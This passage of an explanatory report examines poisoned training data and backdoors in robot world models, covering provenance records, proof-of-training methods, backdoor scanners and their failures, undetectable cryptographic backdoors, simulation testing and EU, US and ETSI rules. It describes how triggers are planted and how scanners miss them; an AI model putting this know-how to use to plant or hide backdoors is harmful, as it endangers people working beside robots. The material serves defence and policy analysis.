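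A complete and truthful history doesn't make a clip safe to train on. An attacker could seed a bias with genuine clips of stable stacks, all filmed on a C2PA-compatible camera, and every credential would be valid. C2PA validators check only that the record is well formed, belongs to the file and hasn't been tampered with. By design, they don't judge whether the history is good or bad. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that authentic data can be incomplete, out of date or physically misleading.

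Discarding all video that looks odd or has no recorded history would also be a mistake. According to the survey, emergency stops and half-hidden pedestrians are unusual but essential for learning where danger begins. Video of near misses often comes from dashboard cameras and bystanders' phones, so a strict credential requirement could remove the footage that a driving model most needs.

### Proving what a model trained on

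Even a perfect manifest doesn't prove that a developer trained the model on the listed clips, or that it used nothing else. An insider could add 250 clips after somebody signed the list. C2PA's format lets a developer name a dataset as an ingredient of a model, but that connection is the developer's own statement. The developer can strengthen it with an attestation covering the software and machines that produced the model. To expose the insider's extra clips, the machines would also have to record everything the training program read, and the user would have to trust whoever controls the machines.

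*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince someone else that certain data produced certain weights. In one approach, the developer commits in advance to the data and to the random seed that determines its order, then saves checkpoints throughout training. A verifier picks two checkpoints, repeats the training from the first using the data listed for that stretch, and compares the result with the second.

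Repeating parts of the training to check them would take a lot of computing for a model like the first Cosmos. If NVIDIA had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints over three months, repeating the stretch between two of them would take 10,000 chips about two hours. A verifier who repeated ten stretches at random would use 1 percent of the original computing time. If an insider had tampered with a single stretch, the verifier would have only a 1 percent chance of picking it. The verifier also has to allow for small rounding differences, which could mask a subtle change.

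Choi and colleagues also describe a test that needs less computation. Models tend to fit examples unusually well for a short time after training on them, so a verifier can check whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data that the developer lists for the stretch of training just before it. This could expose a developer that substituted a completely different dataset. It is much less useful for detecting a few extra clips, because the verifier can test only clips it has, and the insider won't hand over the poisoned ones.

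### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Lawsuits already give developers a reason to keep their sources secret. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, and Longpre and colleagues note that video creators have sued NVIDIA and OpenAI for allegedly training unlawfully on YouTube videos. A public list of every clip could also help attackers by showing them which of their uploads a developer had accepted and which accounts the developer had collected from.

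Developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing only the root of a hash tree built from the register. The 32-byte root reveals nothing about the sources to competitors or attackers, and an independent auditor can examine the full register in private and confirm that it produces the published root. Users would still have to trust the auditor, but this is a reasonable compromise, and it means the need for secrecy doesn't justify keeping no records. Regulators should decide whether developers must disclose more.

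Privacy is a more difficult problem, because a register that connects clips to uploaders contains personal data. Content Credentials can make this worse, since C2PA's own example of a signed photograph includes where it was taken. A location that may be acceptable for a news photographer to share could endanger someone filming in their own kitchen. The standard lets people redact some statements, but each redaction leaves a developer with less to search. A developer that keeps no register, however, can't easily find someone's videos when that person asks it to erase them, which is one of the problems CNIL raised about scraped data.

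Labour is the main expense, and the amount needed depends heavily on when the information is recorded. A collection program can automatically record a video's address, uploader and date as it downloads the file. Recovering these details years later may be impossible if the uploader has deleted the video. Even tracing four models back to PLIP took more than 60 hours.

Robot makers can start with their own fine-tuning data, where a full record is easiest to keep and a few poisoned clips do the most harm. A company that buys 5,000 demonstrations can require the seller to sign each one, and can save a checkpoint of its model before training on them. A dishonest seller could still sign doctored frames, but the company would know whose recordings to remove.

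## Testing a world model before deployment

Records of where data came from help a robot maker trace a fault once somebody has found it, but it would be better to find the fault before the robot starts work. In a checklist, Parmar tells organisations that build or deploy world models to scan each checkpoint for backdoors with one of two programs, Neural Cleanse or ABS. He also tells them to red-team pretrained models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) before fine-tuning. His condition for accepting a model is "zero detected backdoors".

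Parmar calls these criteria indicative starting points, not certified safety standards. Still, a company could easily adopt "zero detected backdoors" as its pass mark, and passing would mean little if the scanners can't detect the backdoors that matter.

### How a scanner reconstructs a trigger

Neural Cleanse is for image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. To make a clean classifier call every road sign a speed limit, somebody would have to change a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor, a small sticker is enough. For each label *y*, the scanner therefore searches for the smallest patch that turns any picture into *y*. The patch consists of a mask *m*, which sets the pixels to cover, and a pattern *p* to paint on them. The search minimises:

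L( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), y ) + λ·|m|

The first term is large when the classifier *f* gives a patched picture *x* a label other than *y*. The second term penalises large patches, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The scanner then looks for a label whose patch is unusually small. Suppose the patches for five labels cover 58, 60, 62, 64 and 9 pixels. The median is 60 and the median distance from it is 2, which the method multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation:

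anomaly index = |9 − 60| / (1.4826 × 2) ≈ 17

According to *BadEncoder* (2021), Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when its anomaly index is above 2. The tiny patch it finds roughly matches the trigger, so the developer can use it to retrain the model to ignore the trigger. ABS instead stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that push the classifier towards one label regardless of the input image.

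Neural Cleanse has problems even with classifiers. It needs more computation as the number of labels grows, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that users need reference models to set the threshold. It can also find a "trigger" that nobody planted. In one example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the reconstructed patch looked like an aeroplane, and the classifier labelled the patched pictures as aeroplanes.

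### Forecasts have no labels

A world model outputs video or latent states, so a scanner has no list of labels to check. In the attack by Shuai and colleagues, for example, the model omits a delivery rider from the predicted frames. A tester could program a scanner to look for missing riders, but another attacker might make the model predict that cartons never topple.

Scanners can fail completely on backdoors of a kind they were not designed to find. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes tests of ODSCAN, a scanner for models that locate and label objects in a picture. ODSCAN is designed to find backdoors that make a model label one kind of object as another. When the attacks instead made models miss every object or detect false ones throughout the scene, ODSCAN classed every model as clean.

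Scanning latent states is also difficult. *BadEncoder* put a backdoor in an image encoder, attached classifiers to it and scanned them with Neural Cleanse. The anomaly index stayed below 2, the detection threshold, every time. A later scanner, DECREE, works on the encoder itself by searching for a small change that gives many different pictures nearly the same latent state. It was more than 95 percent accurate in most cases in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), but Riaño and colleagues found it unreliable on world models.

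A scanner for video could search for a small change to the opening frames that produces a dangerous forecast, but finding one would not be evidence of a planted backdoor, because such changes also exist for clean models. Rathbun and colleagues altered frames so that a clean version of Cosmos sometimes generated a robot arm putting a bomb in a gift box. A backdoored model might need a much smaller change, as a backdoored classifier does, but nobody appears to have tested this.

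Some detectors examine individual inputs while the model is running. Wu and colleagues tried two of these on their backdoored video model. Both were designed for diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, one caught 50 percent of the triggered inputs and the other caught 18 percent.

### What TrojAI found

The largest test of backdoor scanners was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how government testers and their partners produced clean and poisoned models. Research teams submitted scanners, which the testers ran on models the teams had not seen.

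Most scanners used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the user has a reference set. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, reconstructs the trigger. It was arguably the more successful method, especially as models got larger.

The table gives results for trigger inversion as AUC, the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

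| Type of model | Years | Best team's AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text models for narrow tasks | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents in a simple game-like world | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2023–2024 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores are impressive but probably overstate how well the method works. Trigger inversion performed acceptably in just over half of the rounds, and the final report lists results for only 17 of them. Scanners also tended to overfit, learning the peculiarities of one round's models and doing worse on others. Many were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Adapting a method from images to text took the teams a lot of work.

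The perfect score on large language models is especially easy to misread. Reese and colleagues also call these models an unsolved security crisis, because they have so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and its tasks did not include predicting video.

A robot maker would struggle to repeat TrojAI's approach with a foundation world model. Some scanners need a reference set of many similar models, both clean and poisoned, and few organisations can afford to train even one. The TrojAI teams adapted most of their methods to work with less data, which would help.

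The testers also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without any tampering. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and a scanner can mistake this for a backdoor. Natural trojans make it harder to accuse anyone of tampering, but a robot maker has good reason to fix them too, because a robot whose forecasts go wrong whenever a red sticker is on the table is unsafe even if nobody planted the flaw.

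### Scanners for language models

The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on three regularities in backdoored language models:

- **They leak their poison.** If a user enters only the special markers that normally surround a conversation, the model may reproduce examples that the attacker trained it on, including the trigger.
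- **The trigger captures their attention.** The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- **Similar triggers also work.** Part of the trigger phrase, sometimes a single token, is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner collects leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Backdoors with varying output, such as insecure code, were harder to reconstruct. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images or video and recommends using it as one defence among several.

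Other recent results are mixed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined the weights of two small language models without running them and identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who trained a model to evade this method could keep the trigger from ranking first. A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models in its first trial but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared methods on a common benchmark and found that some could flag poisoned models but none could reliably reveal the backdoor.

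Triggers that depend on meaning are particularly hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they assumed that the tester already knows the harmful behaviour. A rider in yellow resembles these triggers more than it resembles a nonsense phrase.

Khilar's method ranks the words in a model's vocabulary, but video has no such list. Microsoft's idea about leaked poison might transfer better. A tester could generate thousands of videos from empty prompts and look for odd content that recurs. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could spot a planted logo when it saw several doctored images together, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody seems to have tried this on a world model.

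### Searching for a rare trigger

Without a scanner, a robot maker can run the model on ordinary footage and check its forecasts. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 10 million frames and the company tests 100,000 frames chosen at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%

The company would need about 30 million independent frames for a 95 percent chance. At 30 frames per second, 30 million frames is less than 12 days of video, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so the company would need far more footage to get that many independent ones. A person or program must also notice that the forecast was wrong.

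The robots process frames much faster. A fleet of 1,000 robots with cameras recording 30 frames per second processes 10 million frames in under six minutes. An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a robot to encounter the trigger by chance, because they can bring it to the robot.

Red-teaming can improve the odds of finding a backdoor because testers choose what to show the model. They could add hundreds of objects to the same scene, one at a time, and look for any that change the forecast for no physical reason. They may not need to guess the exact trigger. In experiments by Shuai and colleagues, a rider in blue and a yellow bicycle also set off the backdoor in some tests, much as partial trigger phrases do in language models. Adding objects would be much less useful for finding a trigger made of faint noise or a particular sequence of camera movements.

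Parmar recommends red-teaming before fine-tuning, which lets a company reject a bad model before spending money on it. The company should also repeat the tests after fine-tuning. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a language model activates a backdoor, so the original checkpoint could pass every test. Fine-tuning can also worsen an unintended flaw. It made the smaller DreamDojo model less likely to predict failures.

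### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 checkpoints on a model hub is poisoned, and that a scanner catches 90 percent of poisoned checkpoints but also raises an alarm on 5 percent of clean ones. If the hub scans 100,000 checkpoints, it should expect the following:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

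Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8 percent) are correct. The hub's staff would have to investigate about 56 alarms to find each poisoned model, and would probably start ignoring the alarms. A robot maker choosing among three checkpoints has an easier decision, because it can reject the one that triggers an alarm and use another.

If a checkpoint passes the scan, the chance that it is poisoned falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This assumes that the attacker did not screen the checkpoint with the same scanner before release. If they did, finding no backdoors provides almost no reassurance.

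A second scanner can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about a quarter of the checkpoints that set off both would be poisoned. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because a natural trojan could set off both scanners. TrojAI's testers found that combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining scanners from one team.

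Published false-alarm rates also need to be based on many more clean models. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models would produce the same result about half of the time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can then secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as a few pence on the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

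The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A malicious trainer hides a signature check in the model. If the least significant digits of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Someone who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ. This guarantee does not extend to someone who can inspect the weights, as users of an open checkpoint can.

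Their other result is stronger but covers only simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the correct data and training program but replaces the program's random numbers with chosen ones that look random. Even someone with all the weights and training data can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice.

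Both proofs concern classifiers, so neither shows that somebody could hide such a backdoor in Cosmos. Both also assume a dishonest trainer. According to the paper, existing defences would probably catch backdoors made by poisoning the data, so the paper's results do not support the fear that someone who uploads videos could plant an undetectable one. The signature trick would also be hard to use through a robot's camera, because ordinary noise would change the exact digits it depends on. Somebody who supplies digital files, such as a seller of recorded demonstrations, would find it easier to use.

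The stronger result affects proposals for proving what a model was trained on. If the developer can freely choose the random numbers used in training, a verifier who repeats part of the training could get a perfect match even though the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

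A backdoor may be removable even if nobody can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers and gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. Suppose a user wants 7 + 5, in arithmetic that returns to 0 after 99. The user picks a random number, say 31, and asks for 7 + 31, which is 38, and 5 − 31, which is 74. The user then asks for 38 + 74 and gets 12. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 7 + 5 gains nothing, because the user never asked for it. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be correct.

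Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for models when the true answers are close to certain mathematical functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. The proofs' only assumptions about the model are ones the user can check directly, so they hold even if an attacker built it.

The assumption about the true answers is hard to meet for a world model. Nobody has a rule that uses forecasts about randomly chosen other scenes to work out whether a mug will fall. A simple polynomial also seems unlikely to describe a sudden event well, such as a mug tipping over an edge. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on practical models.

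A simpler idea is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and combine the outputs. This can help against small alterations, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the backdoor work on the noisy copies too. Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that nobody can yet be certain a backdoor has been completely removed, and the repairs that Riaño and colleagues tried on world models were also inadequate.

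### What world-model benchmarks measure

Developers usually compare world models on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues, in their Stanford brief, describe the main ones:

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| WorldModelBench | How well video generators work as world models |
| WorldScore | Control, quality and movement in generated worlds |
| WorldArena | Visual quality, and usefulness for training, testing and planning robot behaviour |

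Some earlier benchmarks, such as VBench, measure how good a video looks and how well it matches the prompt but not whether it obeys physical laws. Newer benchmarks are better, but Zhang and colleagues report that leading models still fail at basic physical consistency and that a model can score high despite these failures. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

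None of the three benchmarks in the table tests for poisoning. A high score on them is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a poisoned world model can perform almost normally when the trigger is absent.

Benchmarks are more useful against seeded biases. MiraBench exposed the bias towards success in robot world models because its designers included actions that should fail. A robot maker could write a similar test for each kind of accident it worries about.

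### Testing a robot in the model that trained it

Even a good test of the world model does not establish that the robot is safe, and many companies will also want to test the robot in simulation. If they use the same world model that they used to train the robot, the test can repeat the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues compare this to teaching to a flawed test, and give the example of a world model that underestimates how much cars skid in rain.

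Some simple physics shows how large the error could be. A car's braking distance is:

d = v² / (2·μ·g)

A car's braking distance is roughly *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *μ* is the grip between tyres and road, and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose the true grip on a wet road is 0.4 but the world model has learned 0.7. At 20 metres per second, the model predicts a braking distance of about 29 metres, but the true distance is about 51. If the car learns to keep a gap of 35 metres, it passes every simulated emergency stop but crashes on a real wet road, and more tests in the same model would not reveal the problem.

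Buyers may find it hard to avoid such tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that the company selling a self-driving shuttle often owns the most useful simulator for it, because that simulator contains private details about the shuttle's sensors and known failures. A city buying the shuttle may be unable to tell whether it is safe in general or only under conditions the seller picked. Zhang and colleagues therefore want an independent evaluator to choose the test conditions and run the tests.

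### Checks from outside the model

An independent simulator with a grip of 0.45 would put the wet braking distance at 45 metres, so the car with a 35-metre gap would fail. The simulator can be imperfect as long as its errors differ from the world model's. A conventional simulator that calculates physics from rules works well for braking or gripping because it hasn't learned from the same videos. It is less suited to predicting pedestrians' behaviour, and it can contain faults, as Xu, Xiao and colleagues showed when they tampered with the invisible shapes of simulated objects. It will also miss a backdoor unless the scene includes the trigger.

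Comparing several world models is cheaper and covers more situations. A robot maker could give two models the same opening frames and actions and examine the cases where their forecasts differ most. If one predicts that a rider will cross the road and the other shows an empty road, the maker should investigate. The comparison doesn't require a trusted clean copy of either model, which users rarely have.

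The two models need to be independent, and models sold under different brand names may not be. Their developers may have collected the same YouTube videos or used the same captioning model. They may also have used the same components. Cosmos 3, for example, contains a video encoder from Alibaba that other companies can also use. If both models learned from footage in which a certain forklift never tips over, they will make the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. Models that haven't been poisoned will also disagree often, so the robot maker would have to concentrate on differences that could lead to injury.

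Field trials are the best check on ordinary physics because a real wet road can't have the same error as the world model. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping rigorous field tests until better evaluation methods exist, with monitoring and incident reports after deployment. But trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. If a robot completes 300 independent trials without an accident, its true accident rate could be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Zero accidents in 3,000 trials would lower that limit to 0.1 percent, which is still far too high for a machine that repeats a task thousands of times a day.

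A robot maker can get more from a limited number of trials by using cheaper checks to choose them. It could compare thousands of forecasts from two world models, run the most worrying disagreements in a conventional simulator, and then stage the remaining cases on a test track with a dummy in place of the rider. If the models disagreed about riders in yellow jackets, the company would know to put one on the dummy, which it probably wouldn't think to do otherwise.

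## What governments and regulators ask for

A robot maker can test a downloaded world model on its own, but it can't make the developer disclose which videos the model learned from. Governments could require that disclosure, but most of what they have published so far is voluntary advice, and the binding rules cover only some world models.

### Advice on web-scale data

The most detailed official advice on poisoned training data is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It uses the findings of Carlini and colleagues and gives different advice for three kinds of dataset:

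| Dataset | How an attacker gets in | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Published lists of links, such as LAION | Buys expired domains | Publish a hash of every file, and discard downloads that don't match |
| Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia | Edits pages just before the snapshot | Copy pages in random order, or freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them |
| Material collected by a web crawler | Either method, with no curator to notice | Trust only what appears on many sites, or don't use the data |

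The web video behind Cosmos is closest to the last row, where the advice is weakest. The NSA acknowledges that crawled material has no trusted original to hash. It suggests that developers rely on consensus instead, for example by accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites. This works poorly for video because a genuine clip of a near miss may exist on only one account, and an attacker could upload a doctored clip from a dozen.

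The guidance also covers companies that download a finished model. The model's developer should give assurances about the training data and certify that it contained no known compromised material, and users should be cautious about a model without such assurances. Because the certificate covers only known material, a developer that has never looked for doctored clips could still sign it. The NSA also suggests that developers describe how they filter their data and provide test results as evidence that the filters work. A robot maker would learn more from this than from the certificate, but the agency calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and says it can't yet prescribe precise methods.

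The advice is much firmer for data that a company already holds. The company should sign each dataset on arrival, log every change in an append-only database, and abort training if the database fails a certificate check. These steps would make it much harder for an attacker to alter stored robot recordings unnoticed, as in Hu and colleagues' scenario.

Two other NSA recommendations look doubtful for world models. The first is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison. This conflicts with the later finding by Souly and colleagues that extra clean text did little to stop a backdoor from forming. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, more clean data did restore some of the robot's performance, so the method may help more against a seeded bias than against a backdoor. The agency also suggests that a gradual decline in performance probably means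 the world has changed, while an abrupt one points to an attack. But a robot built on a backdoored checkpoint may show no decline until it encounters the trigger.

### Later guidance and a European standard

The closest thing to a successor is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a March update to its supply-chain guidance. Agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA but not CISA, co-signed it. The update tells organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to check that models perform as expected.

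New Zealand's edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, contains the full text. It is more direct than the 2025 guidance about the limits of hashes, which don't reveal changes made before publication. It also recommends choosing models that come with an AI bill of materials and writing audit rights into contracts. It suggests that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model can reduce some poisoning, though this usually reduces performance too. But when Riaño and colleagues tried moderate fine-tuning on a backdoored walking robot, the backdoor kept working.

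The guidance also overstates the evidence of real attacks. It says the earlier joint report "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. That report describes research demonstrations and calls poisoning a viable threat, but it doesn't identify any incidents.

NCSC-NZ links each attack risk in its guidance to a code in the taxonomy that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2025. The taxonomy gives security teams common names for attacks and distinguishes poisoned data from poisoned models, but it imposes no duties. Low-quality or biased data gets no code in the guidance because it isn't an intentional attack. However, the same bias can be planted or accidental. A model might predict that cartons never topple because a rival tampered with its data, which has a code, or because its training footage came from tidy warehouses, which doesn't. A robot maker usually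 can't tell which happened, so it needs one procedure for both.

More specific duties appear in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from a European standards body. Companies can choose whether to follow the standard unless a law or contract refers to it. Those that follow it have to do anything marked "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation. Its main supply-chain provisions are:

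- **Hashes.** Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share.
- **Public training data.** Developers shall document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.
- **Repeat tests.** Anyone who intends to use a released model shall run its evaluations again.
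- **Poorly documented models.** A company that uses one shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the document with its own users.

The provision on public data is the most useful of these. ETSI explains that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and that the record lets developers check whether a reported attack affected their datasets. For video, the record should also include the uploader's account name, which the standard does not require.

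### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring or safety equipment, and for general-purpose models, which many companies adapt for different tasks.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to track where their training data came from and examine it for biases that could affect health or safety. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and "model poisoning", which it describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. A backdoored world model that a robot maker fine-tunes fits that description well.

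These duties don't apply yet, and most robot makers may never face them directly. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, says that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments also removed machinery, which includes industrial robots, from the list of products that must meet the full set of high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this spares manufacturers from having to assess the AI component and the whole machine separately.

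In exchange, Article 3 of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. It already requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, which helps if somebody tampers with a robot's files, but it has no equivalent of Article 15's explicit wording on poisoned training data and pre-trained components. Until the Commission adds one, the robot maker will have to work out what the general wording means for a world model.

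The postponement covers only the high-risk chapter. The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer must tell companies that build on its model what type of training data it used, where the data came from and how it curated the data. It must also publish a summary of the training content.

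However, a developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to give downstream companies that information unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. The exemption makes sense for a volunteer who has published a small model, but it leaves robot makers with the weakest right to information about the models they can most easily download.

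The public summary is still compulsory for open models, but it isn't designed for tracing poisoned data. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets they used and the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by volume of content. If nearly all of the video came from YouTube, a single domain name could cover most of the collection. A robot maker would learn something that NVIDIA's technical reports on Cosmos leave out, but couldn't check whether a particular account had contributed.

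### Which world models count as general-purpose?

The Commission's 2025 guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A rough calculation for the first Cosmos family assumes that each of the 10,000 chips averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of its maximum, for 90 days:

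10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

This is 300 times the threshold, and Cosmos can generate video from text, so it meets both conditions. The total is also above 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. But this higher threshold applies to each model separately, and NVIDIA trained several models in those three months, so the total doesn't show whether any single model crossed it. A model that did would lose the open-source exemption, and its developer would have to give downstream companies much more information.

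The presumption doesn't cover a purely latent world model such as V-JEPA 2, however much computing its developer used, because the model outputs numbers that represent a scene rather than language, images or video. Whether such a model is general-purpose is still open to argument, because the guidelines say a model outside the presumption can qualify if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tran, 2026), describes one latent model's uses in robotics and in answering questions about video. Its developer could reply that the model can do neither without another system attached. The guidelines also give an example of a model that is too narrow to count, one built specifically to simulate weather or physical systems.

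A third kind of model generates video from camera frames and robot actions, without any text. Its status is also uncertain, because it generates a listed type of output, video, but not from text, the listed input.

Classifying models by their output may leave latent world models with the fewest legally required documents, even though they are the kind outsiders find hardest to inspect. Tran points out that when a latent model fails, there is no picture to examine, only the behaviour of the machine that relied on it.

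### California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post information about their training data. It covers systems available to Californians that developers released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The posted information must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data in them, how the developer cleaned them, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data.

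The collection dates could help a robot maker rule out some poisoned videos. If a security researcher reports that an account began uploading doctored videos in March 2026, a model whose data collection ended in 2025 can't have been trained on them. AB 2013 also has no general exemption for open models, but it requires only a high-level summary. A developer could satisfy much of it in a few paragraphs without naming an uploader or giving any hashes.

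California's law defines generative AI by its ability to produce synthetic content such as text, images, video and audio. Cosmos fits that definition, but a purely latent model probably doesn't, which leaves much the same gap as the EU's different definition.

### A robot maker in Europe

Suppose a company in Italy builds robot arms that stack cartons near people in warehouses. It downloads an open world model from an American developer. The model generates video from text and counts as general-purpose but not as a systemic risk. The company fine-tunes it on 64 chips for a week, which takes about 1.5 × 10²² operations at the rate assumed above.

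Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Italian company is under the limit either way, so it doesn't have to publish its own training summary.

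It can look for the following documents about the original model:

| Document | Can the company insist on it? | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | The developer must publish it | Individual videos and uploaders |
| EU information for downstream companies | No, because the model is open-source | The curation details it would have contained |
| California training-data statement | The developer must post it if the system is available there | Anything below the level of a summary |
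| Hashes of the model files | Only if the developer follows ETSI's standard or agrees by contract | Faults already in the files |
| Addresses and dates of scraped videos | Only by contract | Whether someone doctored a video before upload |
| AI bill of materials | Only by contract | Any field the author marks as unknown |
| Certificate of no known compromised data | Only by contract | Poison that nobody has found |

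If the EU summary is missing or vague, the Italian company can complain to the Commission, which has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The company can't enforce the publication duty itself.

The company can copy its request for a bill of materials from a list by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on that spring. The list covers the model's hash, the earlier models it came from, each dataset's hash, origin, collection method and processing, and the methods used to create synthetic data. It creates no requirements, and the working group acknowledges that a bill of materials isn't enough unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. If a world model had a backdoor, those tools would have no record to match it against until somebody reported the backdoor.

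The bigger obstacle is that the requirements apply "only by contract". A company that downloads a free model has usually accepted a standard licence, and the developer has no reason to negotiate. The Italian company would have more influence if it paid for support, or if several robot makers made the request together. It could also write the requirements into its contracts with sellers of robot recordings, who want its money and can change their practices far more easily than the developer of a foundation model can.

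After collecting everything in the table, the company still wouldn't know whether pretraining included 250 clips of cartons that can't be tipped over. If it follows ETSI's standard, it has to repeat the developer's evaluations and explain in writing why it chose a poorly documented model. The standard allows the company to justify its choice on the grounds that every available alternative was documented just as badly, but that doesn't reduce the risk to people working beside the arm.

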